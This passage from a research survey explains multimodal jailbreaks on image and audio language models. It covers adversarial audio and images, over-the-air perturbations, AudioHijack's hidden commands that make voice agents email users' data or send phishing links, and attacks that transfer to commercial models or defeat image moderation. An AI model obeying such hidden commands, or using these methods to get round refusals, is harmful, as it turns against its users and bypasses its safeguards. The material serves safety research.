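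The JALMBench tests also varied the voice, without counting the best of many tries. The average attack success rate was 22.1% with an American accent, 24.5% with an Indian one and 23.8% with an Australian one. A British accent left the average unchanged, but raised the rate for Spirit LM from 27% to 40% and lowered it for SALMONN from 39% to 19%. An accent can therefore greatly change the success rate for a particular model, but it doesn't reliably help the attacker. Changing the language affected the average more. Peng and colleagues suggest that success fell in some languages because the models had little training data in them.

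Recordings by six people had an average success rate of 21.5%, almost the same as synthetic speech, so using synthetic speech is a smaller weakness in these experiments, at least for plain requests.

AJailBench, another 2025 benchmark, has a similar design. According to Feng and colleagues, Song and co-authors turned text jailbreaks into speech and also tested changes to how the speech sounds.

### Noise that works on many requests

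An attacker who uses rewording or repeated sampling has to start again with each new request. The attacker can instead optimise a universal perturbation once and then use it with requests that were not part of the optimisation.

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, produced such perturbations for SALMONN-7B, a small open model that accepts both sound and typed text. They adjusted a recording, with no typed request alongside it, to make the model more likely to output the same 66 derogatory sentences that Qi and colleagues had used to optimise images. They then paired the finished recording with typed requests from a set of 140 that the model normally refused.

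The best recordings succeeded on up to 65% of the requests closest to the 66 sentences, and less often on other kinds of request. The model's performance on 20 simple reasoning questions stayed fairly stable, so the noise hadn't just made its answers incoherent.

Inaudible changes could also work. Audio samples run from −1 to 1, and listeners couldn't hear the noise when ε was 0.001 or less. At ε = 0.001, one recording succeeded on 56.7% of hate-related requests, although the average over all recordings and values of ε was only 17.7%. Gupta and colleagues also optimised a one-second burst of noise to play before other recordings. It succeeded 28.3% of the time on average when played before recordings that weren't used in the optimisation.

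The paper's title reflects how the model transcribed the noise. SALMONN contains part of a speech recogniser, which transcribed the noise as first-person speech when there was no limit on the perturbation. In one transcript, the supposed speaker called himself a bigot. The optimisation therefore seems to have found something like spoken words that establish a hateful character, although a person would hear only noise. This can't be the whole mechanism, because the stealthier recordings kept their original transcripts and still succeeded between 7% and 40% of the time.

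The text these attacks produced was mostly offensive. The AI judge marked an answer as toxic for insults, bias, misinformation, dangerous guidance or even political opinion, so the success rates are a poor measure of how often the model gave usable instructions.

### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

An attacker who uploads a file controls every sample that reaches the model. When a loudspeaker plays the same file, the speaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound, so a precisely tuned perturbation may stop working.

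Gupta and colleagues tested this by recording nine of their attacks with a phone in a quiet room. The average success rate fell from 30.0% to 12.8%, and all nine attacks succeeded less often. The inaudible perturbation's success rate fell from 56.7% to 13.4%. Unoptimised random noise had succeeded about 8% of the time, so the recorded attacks were, on average, only slightly more effective.

Chen, Song and colleagues included echoes in the optimisation itself. A room impulse response is the pattern of echoes that a room adds to a single sharp click. By combining this pattern with a recording, an operation known as convolution and written ⊗, an attacker can estimate what a microphone in that room would pick up. The researchers looked for one perturbation that would work across several requests and rooms. If $u_i$ is a user's request, $x$ the attacker's original sound, $r_j$ a room's response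 and $y$ the chosen output, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{KM}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F(u_i \,\Vert\, (x+\delta)\otimes r_j),\,y\big).$$

The symbol ∥ means that one sound follows another. In this version, the attacker is a bystander who plays the perturbation just after someone finishes speaking to a voice assistant. The bystander doesn't know what the person will say or how long they will speak, so the perturbation must work after many different requests. In the other version, the attacker is the user and adds the perturbation to their own harmful request.

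The attack succeeded 88% of the time for the user and 70% for the bystander when played through the air. Both rates are far above the 12.8% for the phone recordings, but the echoes may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies attacked different models and AUDIOJAILBREAK allowed much larger changes to the sound. Those changes don't need to be inaudible, since they can pass for music, background noise or harmless speech.

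The two success rates also measure different outcomes. When the user was the attacker, an attempt succeeded if a classifier judged that the model had carried out a harmful request. In the main bystander tests, success meant that the model answered an ordinary question with a rude refusal chosen in advance, which sabotages the assistant but doesn't produce dangerous guidance. By that same definition, the bystander attack on GPT-4o-Audio succeeded 13% to 34% of the time, using sounds optimised on other models. GPT-4o-Audio resisted the version in which the user asks for harmful content.

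### Hidden commands and unauthorised actions

If a model can use tools, an altered recording can affect its actions as well as its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied this risk with AudioHijack, a method for indirect prompt injection through sound. When a user plays the altered recording to a voice assistant, the assistant may search the web, download a file or send an email that the user never asked for.

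WhisperInject also hides its attack in harmless-sounding audio, but the attack is meant to produce harmful text. According to Feng and colleagues, Dingeto and co-authors embed harmful content that a model generated. In AudioHijack, the attacker chooses an output that will make the assistant misbehave, even if the words would not break a safety rule.

Software around an assistant typically runs a tool when the model writes a command in a particular format. The attacker therefore doesn't have to put an audible instruction in the recording. The perturbation only has to make the model write the command, and the assistant then carries it out as if the user had asked for it. If $x$ is the original recording, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $c$ the user's request and $r$ the output that the attacker wants, the basic problem is

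$$\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[L\big(F(\hat{x},c),\,r\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p<\varepsilon .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_c$ means an average over many possible requests. The attacker needs this average because they don't know the user's request, and noise that produces the command after one request may fail after another. On Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral, noise optimised for a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the intended misbehaviour, while noise optimised over many requests succeeded at least 77% of the time.

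Chen, Wang and colleagues found that when attacks failed, the model tended to give more attention to the user's request than to the altered recording. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The researchers therefore added a penalty for too little attention to the recording, which made the attacks more successful on new requests.

To keep the recording sounding normal, AudioHijack makes its changes resemble the echo of a room instead of adding noise. The altered recordings scored better on sound quality than those with added noise, and music hid the changes especially well.

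The study reports average success rates of 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, on requests not used in the optimisation. Its detailed results show that this range comes from tool misuse, which the researchers could test on only three of the models. Success ranged from 79% for reading a user's calendar and emailing its contents to 96% for an unwanted web search. The other five kinds of misbehaviour were refusing a request, claiming to hear nothing, stating a falsehood, giving a phishing link and adopting a strange persona. These averaged 84% to 94% across all 13 models. SpeechGPT was the main exception, with rates between 15% and 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust the input.

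A model may start to follow a hidden command but not finish. Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar theft in only 59% of attempts, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The altered section can be a small part of a recording. In 97% of tests with a one-minute recording, a 15-second section made Gemma-3n, the smallest model tested, claim that it couldn't hear anything. With a ten-minute recording, the rate was 58%, and lengthening the section to 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

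Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent altered recordings to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. They got the agents to run sensitive searches, download files from an address the attacker controlled and email a user's information to the attacker. The recordings caused tool misuse in 58% of tests on Microsoft's agent and 65% of tests on the smaller of Mistral's two agents. These rates overstate the chance that a newly made recording will work, because the researchers used only recordings that had already succeeded on their own copies of related models.

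AudioHijack needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Microsoft and Mistral had both published models closely related to their commercial agents, and the researchers optimised their recordings on those published models. Mistral's larger agent used the same audio encoder as the published model but a different language model. The recordings still made that agent misuse tools 41% of the time, but only 14% of attempts produced the intended phishing link.

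## Why does safety training leave images and sound exposed?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. An image or recording gives an attacker many more numbers to adjust than a typed sentence does. Developers teach refusal mostly with text, so a model may not refuse the same request in a picture or in speech. The design of the encoder and of its connection to the language model may affect how well refusal carries over to images and sound. Training a language model to handle images or sound may also weaken the refusals it had already learned.

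### Many small changes

The oldest explanation concerns dimension, the number of values in an input. Goodfellow and colleagues started from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. If the image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, the score moves by

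$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon mn .$$

For a colour image with 150,528 values, ε = 16/255 and an average weight of 0.001, changing one value moves the score by only about 0.00006, but changing every value in the direction that raises the score adds about 9.4. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, this raises a 1% probability to 99%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.02, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel.

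Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the full range. They argued that deep networks are also vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts part of this argument. Many image networks apply one linear function within a small region of possible inputs and a different one in the next. The linear argument holds only if the original and altered images are in the same region. In the paper's experiments, they were in different regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. One set of weights therefore can't describe the whole change. Small effects can still add up within each region, which fits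 the success of attacks that recompute the gradient after every small step.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises another account, from Ilyas and co-authors, in which classifiers use features that are predictive but not robust. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right label, including faint textures that people don't notice. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern without changing the visible object. Models that learn the same fragile features may then fail on the same altered image. The two accounts are compatible, since a network could respond to thousands of fragile features whose weak effects add up.

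*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) extends the dimension account to language models. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for each token, and an attacker who changed those of a single token could dictate up to about 100 tokens of output. Each bit of input controlled a similar amount of output, whether the attacker changed activations or chose different tokens. Images enter a language model as activations, so they give an attacker more bits to control. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each typed token carries about 15 bits, and a request of 100 tokens carries about 1,500. At ε = 16/255, most values in an image can take 33 levels, which adds up to roughly 760,000 bits. The encoder discards much of this, but the image still gives the attacker far more bits than the text does.

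Input dimension can't be the whole explanation. It applies equally to image classifiers that never had safety training, and it doesn't explain attacks that use readable text, an accent or a blank picture.

### The same request in a different form

To study refusal, researchers look at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer. They average the states for requests that the model refuses and subtract the average for requests that it answers:

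$$r=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}} .$$

They call $r$ the refusal direction. If adding $r$ to a hidden state makes the model refuse a harmless request, the direction affects refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *MMAligner* to find out why models refuse fewer harmful requests when part of the meaning is in a picture. They first compared the two forms of each request, using 972 samples from a standard test set. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that each model refused.

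| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

Two AI judges found that the two forms had the same intent at least 97% of the time. When the four open models didn't refuse, at least 83% of their answers fully or partly addressed the harmful request, so misreading the picture explains few of the failures.

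The researchers then took a refusal direction from text and added it to the hidden states of harmless requests with images. The open models refused 68% to 92% of these requests. Changes of the same size in the opposite direction or a perpendicular one caused refusals at most 18% of the time. The high rates are partly due to the method, because the researchers chose a size that had already caused refusals for about half of a small sample of harmless requests. The contrast between directions is better evidence that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present. However, unsafe requests with images often fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of unsafe text requests had hidden states beyond the refusal threshold, compared with 43% of unsafe requests with images.

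Video may weaken refusal further. In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Wang, He and colleagues wrote harmful requests into pictures as readable text and repeated each picture four times to make a video. Inside two Qwen models, the harmful videos were closer to safe videos than the harmful pictures were to safe pictures. The closer a harmful input was to its safe counterpart, the less likely the model was to begin with a refusal (correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 in magnitude).

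Repetition alone had little effect on behaviour. The attack success rate rose from 31.8% to 34.1% on Qwen2-VL and from 25.7% to 29.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. When the pictures also contained a generated scene, repetition slightly lowered the average success rate across five models, from 24.0% to 22.7%. Videos with differently worded frames were even closer to safe video and had success rates of 44.1% and 37.1% on the two Qwen models, but this attack also used a new typed instruction. Wang and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states directly, so they haven't shown that closeness to safe video causes the failures.

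Training experiments also support the coverage explanation. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), safety training with images protected models against image attacks better than training with text did. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that safety training on a new form of request moved harmful requests in that form towards the refusal region.

However, images don't always move a request away from refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 the hidden states for both safe and unsafe pictures pointed towards refusal. A component common to all pictures hid the difference between the two. Subtracting the average state for plain coloured images moved unsafe pictures towards refusal and safe ones away from it.

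Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests. The picture clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 settings, making them stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 40% to 74% for Qwen3-VL-2B, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 62% to 29% for one version of LLaVA-1.5. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL became stricter in its ordinary edition and looser in its reasoning edition. Earlier studies that tested only harmful requests could therefore measure only part of this effect.

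A blank picture has no harmful meaning for a model to misrepresent, so this result needs another explanation. In one model, the researchers measured how the picture changed the hidden state, then added that change to the hidden state for text-only requests. Refusals rose by 21 per hundred requests, while a random change of the same size had no such effect. Merely including an image can therefore make a model more or less likely to refuse.

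### The encoder and its connection

A language model learns to work with particular features from its encoder, and unfamiliar ones can weaken refusal. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses features from the second-to-last layer of its image encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used features from earlier layers instead, pairing a harmless picture with a harmful typed request. LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 became more likely to comply and could still answer coherently. An ordinary user can't make this change, but the experiment separates the effect of the features from the effect of the picture's subject.

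The connection between the encoder and the language model may also leave a gap between image and word features. In one version of LLaVA, image features were more than 30 times as far from word features as word features were from each other. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) links a larger gap to a greater loss of safety. Training the connection to narrow the gap improved safety. In audio, Peng and colleagues found that safety training carried over better in models that interleave sound and text.

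*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) tests whether refusal of spoken requests depends on the audio components or on the language model behind them. Foo and Lee computed a direction that separated 588 harmful spoken requests from harmless ones and removed it at one point in the model at a time. They measured the refusal margin, which compares the model's scores for opening words typical of refusal and of compliance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction about halfway through the language model lowered the margin from 6.9 to slightly below zero. Removing the equivalent direction where the audio enters lowered it by only 0.01. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech.

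These results suggest that refusal of spoken requests depends mainly on what the language model learned from text. They are less conclusive about the audio connection, because Foo and Lee removed only selected directions there. Part of the effect came from the wording of the harmless requests. With more natural wording, the margin dropped by 1.8 instead of 7.1.

A model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless speech without using it to refuse. *SARSteer* (2025) found that the model's representations of the two were separate at every layer, but directions computed from speech failed to control refusal, so the researchers had to compute them from text. The encoder may matter more for images, because *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that changes to early vision layers in Qwen3-VL-4B could increase or decrease refusal.

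### Refusals weakened by later training

Training a model to use images can weaken its safety even on requests that contain no image or sound. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a safety-trained model, to use images after filtering unsafe text and pictures out of the training data. The average attack success rate on text-only requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Neither the size of an image nor its position in the model's internal space can explain failures on text alone. The model also refused 19.6% of harmless questions, down from 68%, so the training had made it less likely to refuse in general.

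A model may still recognise harm after image training. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) found little evidence that models forget their earlier safety training or mistake harmful requests for harmless ones. Image training had made them too compliant, and adding examples of refusal to the training data helped correct this.

Further training on harmless speech can have a similar effect. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three audio-language models without changing their encoders. Training Kimi-Audio on the quarter of the harmless data whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests raised the attack success rate from 4.6% to 87.1%. Training it on a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%.

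The effect of this training also depended on the model's design. In Audio Flamingo 3, one set of recordings raised the success rate from 7.7% to 20.2%, while transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts usually raised the success rate more than speech did. The refusal signal weakened in the late layers of both models, and Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but stopped refusing. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak because they computed its refusal direction from 519 refusals and only one compliant answer.

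In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested recognition more directly, using everyday hazards instead of jailbreaks. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differed only in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light, and asked three models whether a request was safe in each picture. The models wrongly approved 78 unsafe pictures, but in 61 of these cases they correctly answered a separate question about the dangerous detail. When the researchers made later text attend more strongly to the relevant parts of the picture, the models caught 32 of 59 hazards they had missed. Information about the hazard was present in the models but often did not reach the point where they formed their verdict.

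### How the explanations fit together

Let $s$ be the position of a request's hidden state along the refusal direction, and let τ be the threshold beyond which the model refuses. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when

$$s>\tau .$$

The coverage problem is that a harmful request in a picture often has a lower $s$ than the same request in text. Training on a new modality can make refusal less likely for every request, as if it had raised τ. The encoder and its connection to the language model affect how much an image or sound changes $s$, and the input's dimension affects how far an attacker can lower $s$ by altering pixels or audio samples. All four explanations can apply to the same model, and an attacker may need only one of them. If $s$ is already too low to trigger a refusal, readable text in a picture can work without optimisation. If the model would otherwise refuse, optimised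 noise might lower $s$ enough to prevent it.

The interventions best support a version of the coverage explanation in which text and images share a refusal mechanism but harmful images often fail to trigger it. They provide less evidence about dimension, because they used readable text, ordinary pictures, plain speech and blank images rather than optimised noise. They also required access to hidden states, so the evidence about GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash comes only from their answers.

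A single threshold is also too simple for some models. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal margin by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-Omni and another audio model, DeSTA2.5. This turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

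## Do these attacks work on commercial models?

Most attacks on commercial models are developed on an open model and then transferred to the commercial one. Images that make a model describe the wrong scene now transfer to most of the commercial models researchers have tried. Images that make a model give harmful answers transfer less often, and the best results so far depend on first studying the target model's responses.

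### An early failure to transfer

In 2024, the evidence suggested that jailbreak images hardly transferred between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models. They optimised each image to draw harmful and helpful answers to many different requests, then showed it to models they had not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

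An image built to attack one model always jailbroke that model and took fewer than 500 steps to build, whether or not the model's language model had received safety training. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images built to attack eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps to build as an image for one model, but they failed on every model outside the group.

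Images did transfer, at least partly, between closely related models. When two models started from identical parts and one received extra training data, an image built on the first raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was built for. Images also transferred partly to later versions of the same model. An image built on eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack on it. The only related model that resisted even this approach had an extra stage of training for the connection between its encoder and its language model, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on that connection.

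Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that an image may give the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens has roughly $10^{100}$ possibilities, while a 512-by-512-pixel colour image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$, so the optimiser can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of a single model. They thought that tighter constraints on the image might produce attacks that transfer better to other models, and they stressed that transferable attacks may still exist.

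Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered a different explanation, based on where the attack enters the model. Suppose a model computes features $\phi(x)$ from an input and turns them into an output with weights $w$, so that $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second model can compute exactly the same function with rotated features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$. Any change to the input $x$ affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds the same $\delta$ directly to the features, the outputs change by

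$$w\cdot\delta\quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot(Q\delta),$$

and these match only if the two sets of features happen to line up. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the second model typically feels a fraction $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Language models all take text as input, but images reach them as features, so in this account a jailbreak image behaves more like a change to $\phi(x)$. The experiments fit this account. Text jailbreaks built on two vision-language models worked up to 100% of the time on some of 14 other models and not at all on others. Image jailbreaks transferred only between models with closely aligned features.

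### Changing what a model perceives

The same reasoning suggests that attacks on perception should transfer better. Many image encoders are trained on similar collections of pictures and captions, so they tend to represent the same pictures as similar. An attacker who alters a picture of a butterfly so that several open encoders represent it as a bedroom may therefore get the same result from an encoder they have never had access to.

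O-Attack, from September 2026, works this way. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, start with a source picture and a target picture and alter the source until three open CLIP encoders give it features like the target's. Earlier attacks matched only the encoder's final features. O-Attack also matches features from several late layers, because the researchers found that these can resemble the features inside other models at least as closely. It compares many random crops of the pictures and uses captions to push the image towards the target's meaning and away from the source's. In simplified form, the attack looks for

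$$\max_{\delta}\;\mu(\delta)-\lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where μ is the average similarity to the target across the encoders and crops, σ² is how much that similarity varies, and λ sets how heavily the variation counts. The second term penalises an image that fools one encoder very well and the others badly, since such an image has probably exploited a quirk of the first encoder.

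The researchers made 1,000 altered images with ε = 16/255 and asked each tested model to describe them. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten models that they class as frontier commercial systems. The rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and at least 62% on every model in the group. An older attack that used the same three encoders as surrogates averaged 36.2%, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than from better surrogates.

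Success here means that two descriptions were similar, not that the output was harmful. A language model compared the tested model's description of the altered image with its description of the target and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.5 counted as a success. Under the scoring instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. This threshold is lenient, and success rates fell as the researchers raised it. Accidental matches were rare, though, since the weakest attacks in the comparison succeeded about 2% of the time or less.

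Some descriptions mixed the two pictures. When the source was a motorboat and the target was sheep in a field, many models described sheep inside a truck or trailer. Gemini called another altered picture a "surreal, composite image", which might alert a careful user. But the attack also reduced six commercial models' average accuracy on specific questions about the original pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

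The attack is much less reliable when the perturbation budget (ε) is reduced to make the change less visible. On the same six models, the success rate was 81.4% at ε = 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, it ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5.

More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, the attacks' success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high effort. This small rise is better evidence that reasoning fails to protect the model than that it makes the model more vulnerable. Reasoning probably fails to help because the model still starts from the same misleading features, and it can use the extra reasoning to build a more coherent account of the wrong scene.

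O-Attack also weakens image moderation. On a set of unsafe pictures, it cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

#### How small can the change be?

With full access to a model, an attacker can change what it perceives with a much smaller perturbation. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (September 2026), Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked the open model Qwen3-VL. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and gives the language model one set of features, called a visual token, for each region. Their attack alters the source image so that each of its visual tokens moves towards the token at the same position in the target image, the one the attacker wants the model to perceive. This also erases the source image's content from the tokens.

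The test was stricter than O-Attack's. The model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the source object was there, each in a separate conversation. The attack passed this test for 8.7% of 469 image pairs at ε = 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 64.4% at 8/255. For video, the rate was 35.9% at 1/255. The images and videos came from different collections, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

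Many attacks that fell short of complete replacement still produced misleading answers. At 4/255, the model confirmed that the target was present in 80.6% of image pairs, about twice the rate of complete replacement. Qwen3-VL often merged the two scenes into one plausible description. After an attack meant to make it see a cat instead of a dog, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the original picture's sunlit stone steps.

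On the older Qwen2.5-VL, the attack achieved complete replacement for 33.0% of pairs with a budget of 4/255. Zini and colleagues reached 9% on that model by matching the encoder's features, with a budget about three times as large. The two studies used different picture pairs and tests, but the gap suggests that models seemed more robust in earlier results partly because the attacks were weaker.

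These results don't show that a change of 4/255 would fool a commercial model. The study optimised each perturbation on the tested model itself and didn't try it on other models or after compression. It also used a single AI judge without checking its verdicts against human judgments. The results are most relevant to services that run openly published models, because an attacker can download the same parameters. Several of the ten models in the O-Attack test, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, are openly published.

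### Changing what a model is willing to say

To jailbreak a model, an altered image must get it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Changing what the model sees in a picture isn't enough, because the model can still refuse to discuss the new subject. Whether it refuses depends on how its developer trained it.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the kind of constraints that Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. Its attack, UltraBreak, optimises one image on one open model. During optimisation, it randomly moves, turns and resizes the image and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so fragile noise stops working and larger shapes appear, some of which resemble letters. It also rewards answers with roughly the right meaning, rather than answers that begin with one exact set of words.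 On five other open models, the average success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 52.2%.

The gain on commercial models was much smaller. UltraBreak averaged 32.3% on GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 20.0% for the same requests without the attack. All three are small models, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. UltraBreak also changes the typed request to encourage agreement, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the image.

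#### Jailbreak Connectivity

The highest rates on recent commercial models come from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, who ran their experiments in September and October 2026. Their method starts from a geometric idea. An ordinary attack finds one image that works. They find two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and look for a curve of working images between them:

$$\phi(u)=(1-u)^2x_1+2u(1-u)\,x_c+u^2x_2,\qquad 0\le u\le 1 .$$

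The curve starts at $x_1$ when $u=0$ and ends at $x_2$ when $u=1$, and the control image $x_c$ sets how it bends. The attacker adjusts $x_c$ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. On Qwen3-VL, a straight line between two successful images passed through a region of high loss, and only 12 of 21 images sampled from it worked, compared with all 21 from the optimised curve. This suggests that working images can form connected regions, so a defender who blocks one image may leave many other working images nearby.

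To choose images that also work on a different model, the attacker trains two small classifiers for each target. One predicts whether the target will answer an image or refuse, and the other predicts whether its answer will be harmful. The full attack minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{classifiers}},$$

averaged over the curve. The first term makes the image work on an open base model, the second makes the classifiers predict success on the targets, and α sets the balance between them.

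With Qwen3-VL as the attack's base model, an average of 41.94% of GPT-5.6's answers and 47.05% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were judged harmful. With FigStep, which writes the request into the picture as readable text, the averages were 17.25% and 19.71%. The table gives the percentage for each of the 13 categories, averaged over five runs.

| Category | GPT-5.6, FigStep | GPT-5.6, new attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro, FigStep | Gemini 3.1 Pro, new attack |
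|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 12.7 | 34.5 | 33.3 | 67.5 |
| Financial advice | 27.7 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 65.6 |
| Fraud | 22.0 | 50.2 | 23.3 | 53.1 |
| Government decisions | 18.6 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 56.7 |
| Hate speech | 9.7 | 27.1 | 8.6 | 31.7 |
| Health consultation | 7.1 | 24.9 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| Illegal activity | 4.5 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 29.9 |
| Legal opinion | 25.5 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 41.7 |
| Malware | 18.6 | 44.5 | 17.3 | 44.3 |
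| Physical harm | 21.4 | 49.2 | 13.9 | 39.4 |
| Political lobbying | 3.5 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 62.8 |
| Privacy violation | 28.2 | 60.7 | 16.4 | 43.0 |
| Sexual content | 24.6 | 54.6 | 14.5 | 39.8 |

Several of these categories don't involve dangerous guidance. A model that answers a question about investments or contracts may break a usage policy without helping anyone do harm. Cui and colleagues dropped legal, financial and health advice from one of their test sets because these topics could produce misleadingly high success rates. Removing the three categories here lowers the averages only slightly, to 40.4% on GPT-5.6 and 46.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four categories closest to dangerous guidance (fraud, illegal activity, malware and physical harm) average 41% and 42%. The overall averages therefore depend little on the milder topics, although the rates for illegal activity are much lower than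 these averages.

A bigger concern is that GPT-6 judged each answer as either harmful or not, and no expert checked whether the instructions would work. The FigStep rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost twice the 10.1% that Azulay and colleagues measured with five attempts per request, probably because they counted only full compliance and used different requests. The figures for the new attack might also be much lower under stricter grading.

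The commercial results don't include a baseline of the same requests typed as plain text, so they don't show how often the models would have answered without an attack. On three open models, requests typed as plain text succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may behave differently, particularly on requests for ordinary financial or legal advice.

The attack also depends on feedback from its target. To train the classifiers, the attacker needs a set of jailbreak images and a record of how the target responded to them. The attack is still black-box, but the attacker has to send the target suspicious images before the real attempt. In tests on open models, removing the classifier that predicts refusals cut the success rate from 70.0% to 39.3% on InternVL3.5 and from 78.6% to 55.6% on Gemma 3.

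A rival attack called FORCE, designed to make the image rely less on features specific to the base model, reached 66.1% and 74.6% on the same two models without feedback from the target. Such feedback may therefore not be essential for transfer between open models. There is no comparable result without feedback for GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How far the newer results overturn the older one

O-Attack doesn't contradict the 2024 study. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether images could make models answer harmful requests, while O-Attack can make models describe a harmless scene wrongly without having to make them answer a harmful request.

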